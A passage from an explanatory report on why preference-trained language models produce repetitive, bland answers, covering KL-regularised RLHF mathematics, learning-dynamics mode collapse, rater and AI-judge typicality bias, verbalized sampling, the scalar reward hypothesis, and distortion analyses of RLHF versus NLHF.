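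With more than two answers, the result also needs the assumption, stated by Slocum and colleagues, that the raters' choices follow the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to longer lists. Under this model, an answer's share of first choices is proportional to the exponential of its reward. The raters' choices among the three styles don't fit the model. Only 10 percent of raters choose Middling first, but its reward gives it a 38 percent share at β = 1. So β = 1 reproduces the raters' split between two answers, but may not reproduce their first choices among three.

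Slocum and colleagues blame the KL penalty for the loss of variety, which seems odd, since Korbak and colleagues credit the same penalty with preserving it. The disagreement is mostly about β. A single weight controls both the penalty's entropy bonus and its pull towards the starting model. A developer who sets β to 1 to keep the 60/40 split also ties the policy closely to the starting model, bad habits included. Setting β to 0.1 loosens that tie and weakens the entropy bonus with it. (Slocum and colleagues propose giving the two parts separate weights.)

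Magnifying a majority can be useful. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagree on about 37 percent of comparisons in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, and that much of this disagreement is probably random error. If 63 percent of raters pick the correct answer to a factual question, a model shouldn't get it wrong 37 percent of the time. Here a small β works like a majority vote and removes the noise. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) recommends matching a model's answers to the preferences in its reward model only for prompts where the response depends on opinion or taste and no single answer is correct. The exponent 1/β is the same for both kinds of prompt, so a developer can't use one β to remove errors from factual answers while preserving differences in opinion or taste.

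### Collapse during learning

All of this concerns where training would end up if it ran perfectly. When β is zero, as in many recipes for reasoning models, the objective often doesn't determine that end point, because every mixture of equally good answers is optimal. The mixture the policy reaches then depends on the learning process.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this process favours whatever is already common. They study a simplified policy that chooses from a fixed list of outcomes. Each outcome i has an adjustable score z, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities p. Training changes the scores in the direction that raises the expected reward fastest, which gives:

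rate of change of zᵢ = pᵢ · ( rᵢ − average reward )

The bracket is the outcome's advantage, or how much better it is than the policy's average. The factor pᵢ appears because the policy learns from an outcome only when it produces that outcome. The more common of two equally good answers therefore gets more reinforcement, which makes it even more common.

Suppose a policy gives one right answer 50 percent of the time, another right answer 30 percent and a wrong answer 20 percent, with rewards of 1, 1 and 0. The average reward is 0.8, so both right answers have an advantage of 0.2, but the first one's score rises at a rate of 0.10 and the second one's at 0.06. When training has reduced the wrong answer to 1 percent, the equations give about 78 and 21 percent for the right answers. When the wrong answer is down to 0.01 percent, they give 96.5 and 3.5 percent. The closed-form solution would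 instead keep the ratio between the right answers at five to three for any positive β.

The same effect can hold back a better answer. Suppose a policy gives an answer worth 0.9 on 60 percent of its attempts, an answer worth 1 on 10 percent, and worthless answers the rest of the time. The first answer's score initially rises more than four times as fast as the second's.

Sinha and colleagues illustrate the argument with a grid where 35 paths lead to one goal and 7 to another, with the same reward at both. They trained a policy with an entropy bonus and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that compares each attempt with others from the same batch. The policy found both goals early in training, so exploration hadn't failed, but by the end it went to the goal with 35 paths nearly every time.

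GX-Chen and colleagues saw something similar in a language model. They asked Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to pick 1 or 2 at random, and rewarded both numbers equally as long as the format was right. They repeated the training with several values of β and several random seeds. In all but one run, the model ended up giving only one number, usually 1, which it had favoured from the start. According to the closed form, it should have kept its original ratio between the two numbers. Training therefore narrowed the output more than the objective required, plausibly because of the kind of feedback Sinha and colleagues describe. Chance probably played a part too, since a number that happens to come up more often early in training gets more reinforcement.

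Sinha and colleagues go too far, though, when they call collapse inevitable whatever the algorithm or regularisation. A KL penalty changes the objective by adding a term that grows as the policy concentrates, and for any positive β the optimal policy keeps the ratio between any two answers' probabilities finite. The paper also states elsewhere that the penalty opposes collapse. The drift between equally good answers also depends on the update rule. The natural gradient measures a step by how much it changes the probabilities. Under this rule, the logarithm of the ratio between two answers' probabilities changes at a rate equal to their difference in reward, so equally good answers keep their ratio. The paper's abstract describes this simpler relationship, but its theorem has extra factors of p, which produce the feedback.

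### Which answer wins

Maximisation can explain why a model suggests the same café name nine times out of ten, but not why that name is The Daily Grind. With a small β, a reward that favoured surreal names would make the model suggest the same surreal name over and over. The reward and the starting model determine which name the model favours, and β controls how strongly it favours that name over the others.

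The result can depend heavily on the starting model. In the table above, the middling style began with a third of the probability and reached 79 percent at β = 0.1. If the starting model had used that style only 1 percent of the time and split the rest between terse and florid, the middling style would have reached just 7 percent at β = 0.1 and 36 percent at β = 0.05, even though it had the highest reward.

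A single scalar reward doesn't have to cause collapse either. The 60/40 split at β = 1 is already a counterexample, and *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives a more general one. It considers a target distribution with two separate peaks and chooses a reward that makes the optimal policy reproduce it exactly. In the notation used here, the reward is:

r(y) = β · log( target(y) / π₀(y) )

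Putting this into the closed form cancels π₀ and leaves the target. The reward is positive for answers that the starting model gives too rarely and negative for those it gives too often. Suppose the model gives one good answer 90 percent of the time and another 10 percent, and a developer wants an even split at β = 0.1. The rarer answer then needs a reward 0.22 higher than the other, which is about what a 55/45 preference among raters would produce.

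This reward is a single number that scores one answer at a time. But to specify it, a developer has to know how often the starting model gives each answer and how often people want to see that answer. Developers usually derive rewards from raters' judgements of which of two answers is better, and these judgements provide neither frequency. The counterexample shows that a scalar reward can produce the right mixture of answers, but a reward obtained in the usual way would do so only by luck.

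### How far the formula applies

The percentages above come from an idealised calculation that treats each complete answer as a separate item whose probability training can set freely. A real model produces all its answers from shared weights, so changing the probability of one answer also affects others. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the model may be unable to represent the target distribution.

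The formula also depends only on the ratio r/β, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, and a value of β means little without the scale of the rewards. Bradley-Terry fixes the scale by tying rewards to the odds of a rater's choice, but the reward of 1 that a checker gives for a correct answer is arbitrary. A β of 0.01 can therefore mean quite different amounts of optimisation in a mathematics recipe and a chat recipe.

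Finally, the calculation assumes that training reaches the optimum. Developers often stop well before that, and a policy whose training stops early can be much more varied than its β would suggest. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping once the policy has moved a chosen distance from the starting model, and it treats the mathematical limit as only suggestive of what happens in practice. Korbak and colleagues note that in Anthropic's experiments the expected reward rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence throughout training, which their theory doesn't explain.

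## The view that raters' taste for familiar text is the cause

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) trace predictable answers, such as The Daily Grind as a café name, to the people who rate answers. In a summary of the paper, they write that the algorithms are only part of the problem: "It's also us humans." They argue that raters prefer familiar, expected text to equally good unusual text, and that a reward model learns this preference along with the rest of the raters' judgments. They call this preference typicality bias. It doesn't depend on raters disagreeing, since all of them may share it.

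The argument draws on several findings in psychology. People come to like things more simply by encountering them more often, which is known as the mere-exposure effect. The paper cites Robert Zajonc's 1968 work for this. Readers also tend to judge a text truer and better when it is easy to take in, and people seem to accept information less critically when it fits what they already believe. These findings make a bias among raters plausible, but they don't show how large it is.

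### How the bias sharpens a model's habits

Zhang and colleagues measure how typical a text is by the probability a base model gives it. With the prompt left out, their reward is:

r(y) = q(y) + α · log π₀(y)

Here q is the true quality of an answer and α is the weight that raters give to typicality. If α is zero, raters judge quality alone. Putting this reward into the closed form for the best policy under a KL penalty turns the new term into a power, because exp( (α/β) · log π₀(y) ) equals π₀(y)^(α/β). The result, where ∝ means "is proportional to", is:

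π*(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp( q(y)/β )

The last factor is the same for all equally good answers, so it doesn't affect their relative probabilities. Among these answers, training raises the base model's probabilities to the power 1 + α/β and rescales them to add up to 1. Without the bias, the exponent is 1 and the answers keep their original proportions. Any positive α shifts probability from the rarer answers to the more common ones.

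The paper's main estimate of α is 0.57. With β at 0.1, the exponent is 1 + 0.57/0.1, or 6.7. Suppose the base model suggests The Daily Grind 20 percent of the time and eight equally good names 10 percent each. The Daily Grind is then twice as likely as any rival before training and 2^6.7, or about 104, times as likely after it, which raises its share to 93 percent.

An unusual answer can still become more common than a familiar one if it is good enough. Suppose the base model gives it a tenth as often. The formula makes the two equally common when the unusual answer's lead in quality is (α + β) · log 10, or 1.54. Raters without the bias would prefer an answer with that lead 82 percent of the time. If α were zero, a 56 percent preference would be enough. Optimising harder helps the unusual answer little, because the bias is part of the reward. Even as β approaches zero, the required preference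 falls only to 79 percent.

### Measuring the bias

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings of each answer's correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, and tested whether the more typical answer in each pair got the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated α at 0.57 when they measured typicality with Llama 3.1 405B Base and 0.65 with GLM 4.5 Base, each with a standard error of 0.07. Using all 28,283 pairs and adjusting for correctness lowered the estimates to 0.46 and 0.49.

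These estimates fit the formula less neatly than the café example suggests. The regression used an answer's average log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word), while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. The two are the same only for answers one token long. If every café name were four tokens long, the weight would be 0.57/4, the exponent would be about 2.4, and The Daily Grind would get 40 percent of the suggestions instead of 93 percent.

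For longer answers, the ratings themselves are a safer starting point. When one answer was more typical than the other by one standard deviation, its odds of getting the higher helpfulness rating were about 1.42 to 1, a probability of 59 percent. At β = 0.1, training raises those odds to the tenth power, which multiplies any advantage the typical answer already had by about 33. The bias is therefore mild in any one comparison, and most of its effect comes from strong optimisation. The formula also uses the same symbol for the base model and the model at the start of reinforcement learning, although supervised fine-tuning usually takes place between the two.

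Zhang and colleagues then checked four more preference datasets with five base models. The preferred answer was the more probable one in roughly 52 to 62 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent by chance. They had no separate correctness ratings for most of these datasets, so some of the excess may be due to raters preferring correct answers, which may also be more probable.

### Asking for several answers with probabilities

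The paper's remedy, verbalized sampling, changes only the prompt. The user asks for several responses with their probabilities, such as five jokes about coffee. A collapsed model asked for one joke gives its most likely joke, but its most likely response to a request for five contains five different jokes. Zhang and colleagues prove that such a response could reproduce the base model's distribution exactly, but only if the stated probabilities are accurate. In one check, they had Claude 4 Sonnet name US states with probabilities and averaged ten trials. The averaged distribution was close to how often each state appears in a large pretraining corpus, with a KL divergence of 0.12, whereas direct requests kept producing California and Texas.

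The creative writing tests covered poems, stories and jokes. When asked directly for a story opening with "Without a goodbye", a model wrote three times about a woman called Elara who had vanished and left her side of the bed cold. With verbalized sampling, the stories were about an email from a friend moving to Patagonia, the last star going out, and a DJ collapsing behind his turntables. The researchers computed diversity from how much the texts differed in meaning, and found it was 1.6 to 2.1 times as high with verbalized sampling as with direct prompting.

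People also rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Task | One answer per request | List of answers | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, asking for a plain list produced nearly all of the improvement. The probabilities mattered more for poems and stories, but an independent test casts doubt on how much the probabilities add in general. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) asked models simple questions with many valid answers and allowed up to 100 answers each. GPT-4o covered 92.8 percent of the valid answers when the prompt just asked for all of them, 87.2 percent when probabilities were added to that prompt, and 77.6 percent with the original verbalized sampling prompt. The wording of the request apparently mattered more than the probabilities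 did.

Quality held up fairly well in Zhang and colleagues' tests, as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The basic method lowered quality somewhat, but less in larger models. Versions that had the model reason first, or spread the request over several turns, improved quality in the larger models. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as their smaller counterparts, GPT-4.1 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

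In a dialogue test, models played people whom a persuader asked to donate part of a small payment to the charity Save the Children. Verbalized sampling brought the distribution of donations closer to that of real participants. GPT-4.1 with this prompt did about as well as a small Llama model fine-tuned on the human dialogues, though the simulated donors still wrote in more complex sentences than people. On 40 open questions such as "Name a US state", the method produced more of the valid answers than the other prompts did, and nearly all its answers were correct.

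A prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so if it brings out variety, training had suppressed that variety without erasing it. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) found that models asked to choose evenly among several options gave the same option more than 94 percent of the time, even though they could describe the correct distribution. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) recovered variety by restoring some of a model's pretrained layers, and this still helped when combined with verbalized sampling.

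Verbalized sampling recovers only part of the lost diversity. In tests on poems, a 70-billion-parameter model from the open Tulu 3 family, after preference training, kept 23.8 percent of the base model's diversity with direct prompting and 66.8 percent with verbalized sampling. The remaining third may be gone from the model, or this prompt may not elicit it.

The prompt's success is also weak evidence that typicality bias caused the collapse. A model that had collapsed through strong optimisation of an unbiased reward would respond to the prompt in the same way, because it too would have one most likely joke and a separate most likely list of five.

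### Familiar, or better written?

The case for the bias therefore depends on α, but α can be positive even if raters have no such bias. Two equally correct answers may still differ in clarity, grammar, tone and completeness, all of which affect how helpful they are. A base model gives low probability to garbled or irrelevant sentences, and raters have good reason to dislike them. *A Probability–Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* (2024) predicts that reward and probability will rise together when the reward reflects quality and the language model is well calibrated. The regression may therefore include in α some of what belongs in q.

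People's preference for typical text also has limits. *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* (2022) found that high-quality text tends to be about as probable as an ordinary sample from the model, and much less probable than the most probable text available. Ratings in *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026) are consistent with this. Text from beam search, a method that looks for high-probability continuations, averaged 2.00 out of 5, compared with 3.26 for human writing. So α · log π₀ is at best a rough description of how raters choose between two ordinary answers, and extending it to the extremely probable text that a small β favours would be a mistake.

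One-word answers offer a cleaner test because grammar and clarity hardly affect their scores. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as a reply to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Eight of the ten gave significantly higher rewards to words that are more frequent in English. Positive words tend to be frequent, so the researchers controlled for emotional tone. The effect remained in five models for this question, in two when the question asked for the "best" thing and in eight when it asked for the "worst". The effect was not overwhelming, since one model ranked "sonder", a word coined in 2012, near the top.

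Christian and colleagues compare this to the mere-exposure effect, but they suspect it comes from the base models on which developers build reward models. *RewardBench 2* (2025) offers some support, as it found that reward models slightly favour text from their own base model, whatever data they were trained on. If so, a reward model could favour typical text even if no rater did, and hiring raters with more adventurous tastes would not fully fix the problem.

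Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, looked for a related bias in five recent reward models, using 4,800 answers to prompts from real users. They measured how much more probable each answer was under one language model than under a panel of others, and correlated this with the answer's reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value and reached 0.2 to 0.4 for particular language models, some positive and some negative. This measure subtracts the typicality that is common to all the models, so it detects a preference for a particular model's style and provides little evidence about α.

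### AI judges

Many developers now use language models instead of people to make the comparisons, but these AI judges also seem to favor familiar text. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) found that they overrated answers with low perplexity, meaning text that is predictable to a model, whether or not they had written it. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), people and a language model rated human and AI stories without being told who wrote them. The AI judge strongly preferred the AI stories, and its scores differed significantly from the human ones on all 11 aspects of creativity.

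Predictability explains only part of judges' preferences. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) compared answers in different languages and found a correlation of only about −0.3 to −0.4 between a judge's preference and perplexity. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that judges still favoured their own outputs among the texts most predictable to them, clearly on a coding benchmark and barely on a medical one.

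*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) tests writing and judging separately. Training after the base stage made models write more predictable stories, but it did not increase their preference for the more predictable of two stories when they judged which was more creative. That counts against a feedback loop in which each generation of judges prefers bland text more than the last. The evidence is shaky, though, because every trained judge failed a basic competence check. One of them chose a story with its words in scrambled order over the original 87 percent of the time.

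### Why more data would not help

If raters have this bias, collecting more comparisons won't remove it. Their choices follow q + α · log π₀, and Bradley-Terry training on unlimited data recovers exactly that sum. Adding raters averages out individual errors but not a bias they all share. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) likewise concludes that a perfectly estimated reward can preserve the bias.

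A developer can't tell from the comparisons alone whether raters are biased. Raters who value q but lean towards typical text make the same choices as unbiased raters who think typical text is better. To tell them apart, the developer needs an outside measure of quality. Zhang and colleagues used correctness, which works better for factual questions than for poems.

None of this depends on the reward being a single number. A developer who knew α could subtract α · log π₀ from the reward, leaving q, which is also a single number. (If part of α is really a preference for clear writing, the subtraction would encourage clumsy text.) Separate scores for humour, clarity and tact might each contain the same bias if they came from the same raters.

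Models also collapse without any raters, as GX-Chen and colleagues' model did when choosing between 1 and 2. Some of the habits people complain about aren't familiar from human writing. Elara, for example, is a rare name, and a taste for the familiar should favor common names like Emma and Sarah. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) lists Elara as a habit of Google's Gemma models. It also cites work that traced a similar habit, stories with a lighthouse and someone called Elias, to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data.

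## The view that one number is enough

A developer who learns that raters overrate familiar text can correct the reward and still train on a single number. Defenders of scalar reward argue that every other fault can be fixed the same way. If a model is bland or flatters its users, they think its developers rewarded the wrong thing and should correct the reward rather than add more numbers.

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, proposed that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be understood as maximising the expected sum of a scalar signal. This general claim is called the reward hypothesis, and Taha dates it to 2004 in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*. For a chatbot, the sum usually has one term, because the reward model scores each finished answer once.

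In 2021 Sutton, David Silver, Satinder Singh and Doina Precup published a bolder version, *Reward is enough*, in which they argued that intelligence itself serves to maximise reward. To show how a simple reward can call for complicated behaviour, they imagined an agent that gets one point for every round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might have to learn how tides move pebbles, persuade people to help and set up a pebble-collecting company. In a conversation that AIhub published the same year, Sutton described intelligence as just "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals".

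*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) compares the pebble collector to the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that uses up the world's resources to make paperclips. It also argues that learning from one reward is a special case of learning from several, rather than the other way round, because a single reward is a list of rewards with one entry.

The critics' main mathematical objection concerns weighted sums. Suppose a blunt answer scores 1 for candour and 0 for tact, a soothing answer scores 0 and 1, and a balanced answer scores 0.45 for both. If the two weights add up to 1, the balanced answer always totals 0.45, while either the blunt or the soothing one totals at least 0.5, so no choice of weights puts the balanced answer first. This result is the opposite of the common complaint that a single reward makes models averaged.

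But a developer could reward each answer by the lower of its two scores. The balanced answer then gets 0.45 and the others get 0, and the reward is still a single number. The objection therefore applies to weighted sums, not to scalars in general. Vamplew and colleagues also mention strict priorities, such as putting harmlessness first and using helpfulness only to break ties. No scalar can represent such an order if the scores vary continuously. If raters give whole-number grades from 0 to 10, though, 11 times the harmlessness grade plus the helpfulness grade ranks the answers correctly.

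Vamplew and colleagues add evidence from biology. Animals have separate drives such as hunger and thirst, and they don't trade these off at a fixed rate, because food is worth more to a hungry animal. A scalar reward can allow for this if it depends on the animal's state, just as a chatbot's reward depends on the prompt.

### What a single number can express

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) tested the reward hypothesis formally. They imagined someone who has a task in mind and can convey it to a learning agent only through rewards. The rewards are Markov, meaning that they depend on the current situation and action but not on anything earlier. The task could be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of sequences of events. For each kind, they proved that there are tasks no Markov reward can express.

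One such task is to walk across a grid in any direction as long as the direction never changes. Another is to act differently in two situations. Suppose Bob passes through both and has the same two actions available in each. Two of his four possible policies vary the action and two repeat it. Because the rewards for the two steps add up, the two varied policies together earn as much as the two repetitive ones. If both varied policies earn the maximum, both repetitive ones must too, so no Markov reward can make the two varied policies the only optimal ones.

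Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting some of the sets had no suitable reward. The share of sets with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Their algorithm finds a suitable reward, or establishes that none exists, in polynomial time. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) later listed the reward hypothesis among the field's dogmas.

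These proofs restrict what the reward can depend on. If Alice could see both of Bob's actions before rewarding him, she could give him one point whenever they differed. A reward model in RLHF scores a whole answer, so it can penalise repetition within it. But it is not given the policy's answers to other people who asked the same question, so variety across conversations raises the same difficulty as Bob's task.

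*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) works out exactly when the hypothesis holds. It treats a goal as preferences over histories (sequences of events) and over gambles between histories. For the hypothesis to hold, these preferences must satisfy five axioms. Four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice, and the fifth is new.

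| Axiom | What it requires | A goal that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Any two options are comparable | Refusing to rank justice against mercy |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | Following majority votes that go round in a circle |
| Independence | Mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is preferable | Preferring a random choice between two equally good café names to either name |
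| Continuity | If B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B | Refusing any chance of a harmful answer, whatever the benefit |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same step before two histories multiplies the strength of preference between them by a factor that depends only on that step | Wanting two actions in a row to differ |

Bowling and colleagues proved that a goal satisfies all five axioms if and only if some Markov reward r and discount γ express it, so that the value u of a history obeys:

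u(step, then the rest) = r(step) + γ(step) · u(the rest)

They also formalised the theorem in the proof checker Lean. The first four axioms are enough if the reward can depend on the whole history, as it roughly does in RLHF. The fifth axiom therefore matters less for chatbots.

The independence axiom matters most for blandness. It implies that alternating between two equally good café names is only as good as always giving one of them. Maximising an expected score produces the same tie.

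A defender of scalar reward can change what the reward scores. If the model suggests ten names and the reward scores the whole batch, "ten different names" becomes a definite outcome, and preferring it breaks no axiom. Bowling and colleagues do something similar for some goals that involve risk, which a scalar reward can express when the description of the state includes more information. Adding a KL penalty also works, because the penalty isn't an expected score of single answers. This is how a scalar reward could reproduce a chosen mixture of answers exactly in the earlier example.

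The goal of being as helpful as possible while keeping average harm below a limit can violate both independence and continuity, so Bowling and colleagues conclude that such goals fall outside the hypothesis. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) derives conditions for three other classes of task, which involve several objectives, attitudes to risk, or what an agent could do rather than what it does.

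The theorem also concerns the goal of one agent or designer. Even if each rater satisfies the axioms, the majority preferences of a group of raters can form a Condorcet cycle, which no scalar can represent. A defender of RLHF could reasonably choose a different target, the average value that users place on each answer, which a scalar can express.

### Whether RLHF learns the right number

Even if a suitable number exists, people may not be able to find it. Vamplew and colleagues give the example of a squirrel. Even if its behaviour maximises a single number for survival, knowing this doesn't help an engineer write a reward that would make a robot behave like a squirrel.

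RLHF also starts with less information than the theorem assumes. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, choices between gambles show how strong a person's preferences are. If someone finds answer B exactly as good as a coin toss between A and C, then B's value is halfway between theirs. RLHF raters compare definite answers rather than gambles, so the strength of their preferences shows only in how consistently they choose. Pooling the comparisons makes that consistency harder to see.

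Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much average utility users can lose this way. They define distortion as the best average utility any permitted policy could give users, divided by the average utility the trained policy gives them. They take the worst case over all possible populations of users and assume unlimited comparisons. A distortion of 1 means the trained policy does as well as the best permitted policy, and a distortion of 3 means users could be getting three times as much utility on average.

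In their model, each user values every answer at somewhere from 0 to 1 and chooses between answers by a personal version of the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(user picks A over B) = σ( s · ( u(A) − u(B) ) )

The number s measures how reliably choices follow values. (Papers on distortion call it β, but this report uses β for the KL weight.) At s = 5, a user who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one 99.3 percent of the time, but only 62 percent of the time if the values are 0.1 and 0.

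Gölz and colleagues prove that if each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below:

D(s) = (s/2) · (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s))

This is about 1.1 at s = 1, 2.5 at s = 5 and 5 at s = 10. The proof uses a population much like the one in the Pell Grant example. Suppose just under 20 percent of users value a special answer at 1 and all others at 0, while the rest value the special answer at 0 and all others at 0.1. At s = 5, each answer in any pair is then chosen half the time. The special answer's average value is about 0.20 and every other answer's is 0.08, but the comparisons don't reveal this difference. The loss comes from the comparisons, so it would occur with or without a scalar reward.

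### The dispute over RLHF's losses

RLHF can do worse than D(s). With no limit on how far the policy moves from the starting model, RLHF picks the answer with the highest Borda count. Gölz and colleagues show that its worst-case distortion is then at most D(s) squared and, for large s, at least about s. Limiting how far the policy moves can make the loss far larger. The following example, at s = 5, uses the structure of their proof.

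| Answer | Value to 97% of users | Value to 3% of users | Average value | Share of the comparison pool | Share of the starting model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1 | 0 | 0.97 | 99% | almost none |
| Plain | 0.2 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.5% | about half |
| Niche | 0 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.5% | about half |

Almost every comparison involves the excellent answer. The niche answer beats the excellent one 3.6 percent of the time, because it has a few devoted supporters, and the plain answer does so 3.2 percent of the time. The niche answer therefore gets a slightly higher reward than the plain answer, even though the plain answer would win 71 percent of direct comparisons between the two.

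This matters because the policy can't switch to the excellent answer, which the starting model almost never gives and a limit on KL divergence keeps rare. Suppose the limit is log 2, which is enough to let the policy drop either of the two common answers. Maximising the reward then makes it give the niche answer nearly every time. Users get an average of about 0.03 when they could have had 0.19, a ratio of more than 6. In the general version of this example, the ratio grows exponentially with s. Gölz and colleagues also show that no function of s limits the loss if the two answers in each comparison may depend on each other.

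An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) searches, without fitting a reward, for a policy that no other permitted policy would beat in more than half of comparisons. Gölz and colleagues prove that however developers choose the comparisons and the starting model, its distortion never exceeds D(s), which is the best worst-case guarantee any method can give.

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a 2026 reply by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, defends RLHF by arguing that the exponential loss comes from the mismatch between the comparison pool and the starting model. In the example above, a pool drawn from the starting model would consist almost entirely of plain and niche answers, so plain would win most comparisons and get the higher reward. (Nika Haghtalab is an author of both papers.)

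Oko and colleagues measure the mismatch with B, an upper limit on the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's frequencies in the two distributions. If no answer is more than ten times as common in one as in the other, B is log 10, or about 2.3. In what they call a representative regime of KL regularisation, worst-case distortion grows in proportion to s times B, ignoring logarithmic factors. When the distributions match, distortion grows only in proportion to s, which is the best possible rate up to a constant. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* concludes that diverse preferences alone do not usually make RLHF break down.

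The two papers are compatible. Gölz and colleagues left open how RLHF performs when the comparison pool matches the starting model, and the reply's result for that case is favourable to RLHF. The reply also analyses RLHF with reward clipping, a modification that cuts off extreme rewards before they can affect the policy.

| Setting | Worst-case distortion of RLHF | Worst-case distortion of NLHF |
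|---|---|---|
| No KL limit | Up to D(s) squared, and at least about s when s is large | D(s) |
| KL limit, any comparison pool | Grows at least exponentially with s | D(s) |
| KL limit, pool matches the starting model, rewards clipped | Grows in proportion to s | D(s) |

Developers who ask raters to compare the starting model's own answers are close to the favourable case, but those who reuse a public dataset of other models' answers may not be. All these figures are worst cases, so they don't show how much an actual chatbot's users lose.

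Even with well-chosen comparisons, RLHF doesn't necessarily achieve the highest average welfare. According to a theorem in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026), giving some training examples slightly more weight at the RLHF solution would raise total welfare, and giving others more weight would lower it. These effects average to zero, but total welfare can be at its maximum only if each effect is zero.

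### When narrowing helps

A defender of the single number can also accept that training narrows a model's answers and argue that this benefits users. If someone asks for the boiling point of a liquid, any variation in the answer is error. Reliability matters too, because a bank that tests a customer-service model on a thousand questions wants customers to get the kind of answers it tested.

Narrowing also removes bad outputs. Suppose the starting model gives a harmful reply once in 100 attempts, and the reward model scores it 1 lower than the safe reply. At β = 0.1, the best policy gives the harmful reply about once in 2.2 million attempts. The same β would suppress a good but unusual poem just as strongly if it scored 1 lower than a familiar one. Only measurement can show how much of the variety lost in real models consisted of bad outputs.

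*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) illustrates the difference with two small studies. One used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 played 16 personas and rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?", two of which were wrong.

The researchers generated comparisons from the ratings and trained policies on them. They then measured distortion for groups such as coffee experts or parents by comparing each group's result with the best single distribution for that group. The table shows the average distortion for the worst-off group.

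| Policy | Coffees | Answers about the sky |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, every option equally likely | 1.12 | 1.74 |
| NLHF, one distribution for everyone | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Trained to use each person's group memberships | 1.08 | 1.07 |

Training one distribution for everyone helped the worst-off group on the question about the sky, partly because the untrained policy answered it wrongly a third of the time. On the coffee question, it raised the population's average but left several groups worse off than a random choice would have. NLHF has no scalar reward, so the harm to those groups came from giving everyone the same distribution.

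A model that gives everyone the same answer can also achieve the highest average utility possible when all users share one distribution of answers. Brodkey and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of user and two answers, where each type values its own answer at 1 and the other at 0. Always giving the first answer, always giving the second and choosing at random all yield an average of 0.5. All three policies therefore have a distortion of 1, which counts as perfect, even though always giving the first answer leaves half the users with nothing. A policy that matched its answer to each user's type would average 1.

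Distortion also doesn't measure how much a single person values variety. Each answer has a fixed utility in these models, so suggesting The Daily Grind for the tenth time is worth as much as suggesting it for the first.

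## How alike the outputs of current models are

All of these explanations assume that models are repetitive. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 70 models and found that each one repeats itself and that different models often give nearly the same answer. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that much of the measured similarity arises because the answers all respond to the same prompt, though some excess similarity remained. Simple counts of repeated answers also show heavy repetition on some tasks, but in one comparison with people, two of four models gave more varied answers than the humans did.

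### Fifty answers to the same query

Jiang and colleagues collected 26,070 open-ended queries from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and used 100 of them in their main tests. People asked for things like mottos, product descriptions and advertisements, so each query has many good answers. Every model answered each query 50 times. The sampling settings excluded only the least likely words at each step, which left plenty of room for chance.

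To compare two answers, the researchers used an embedding model, a network that turns a text into a long list of numbers called a vector. Texts with related content tend to get vectors that point in similar directions. The similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their vectors u and v:

similarity = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

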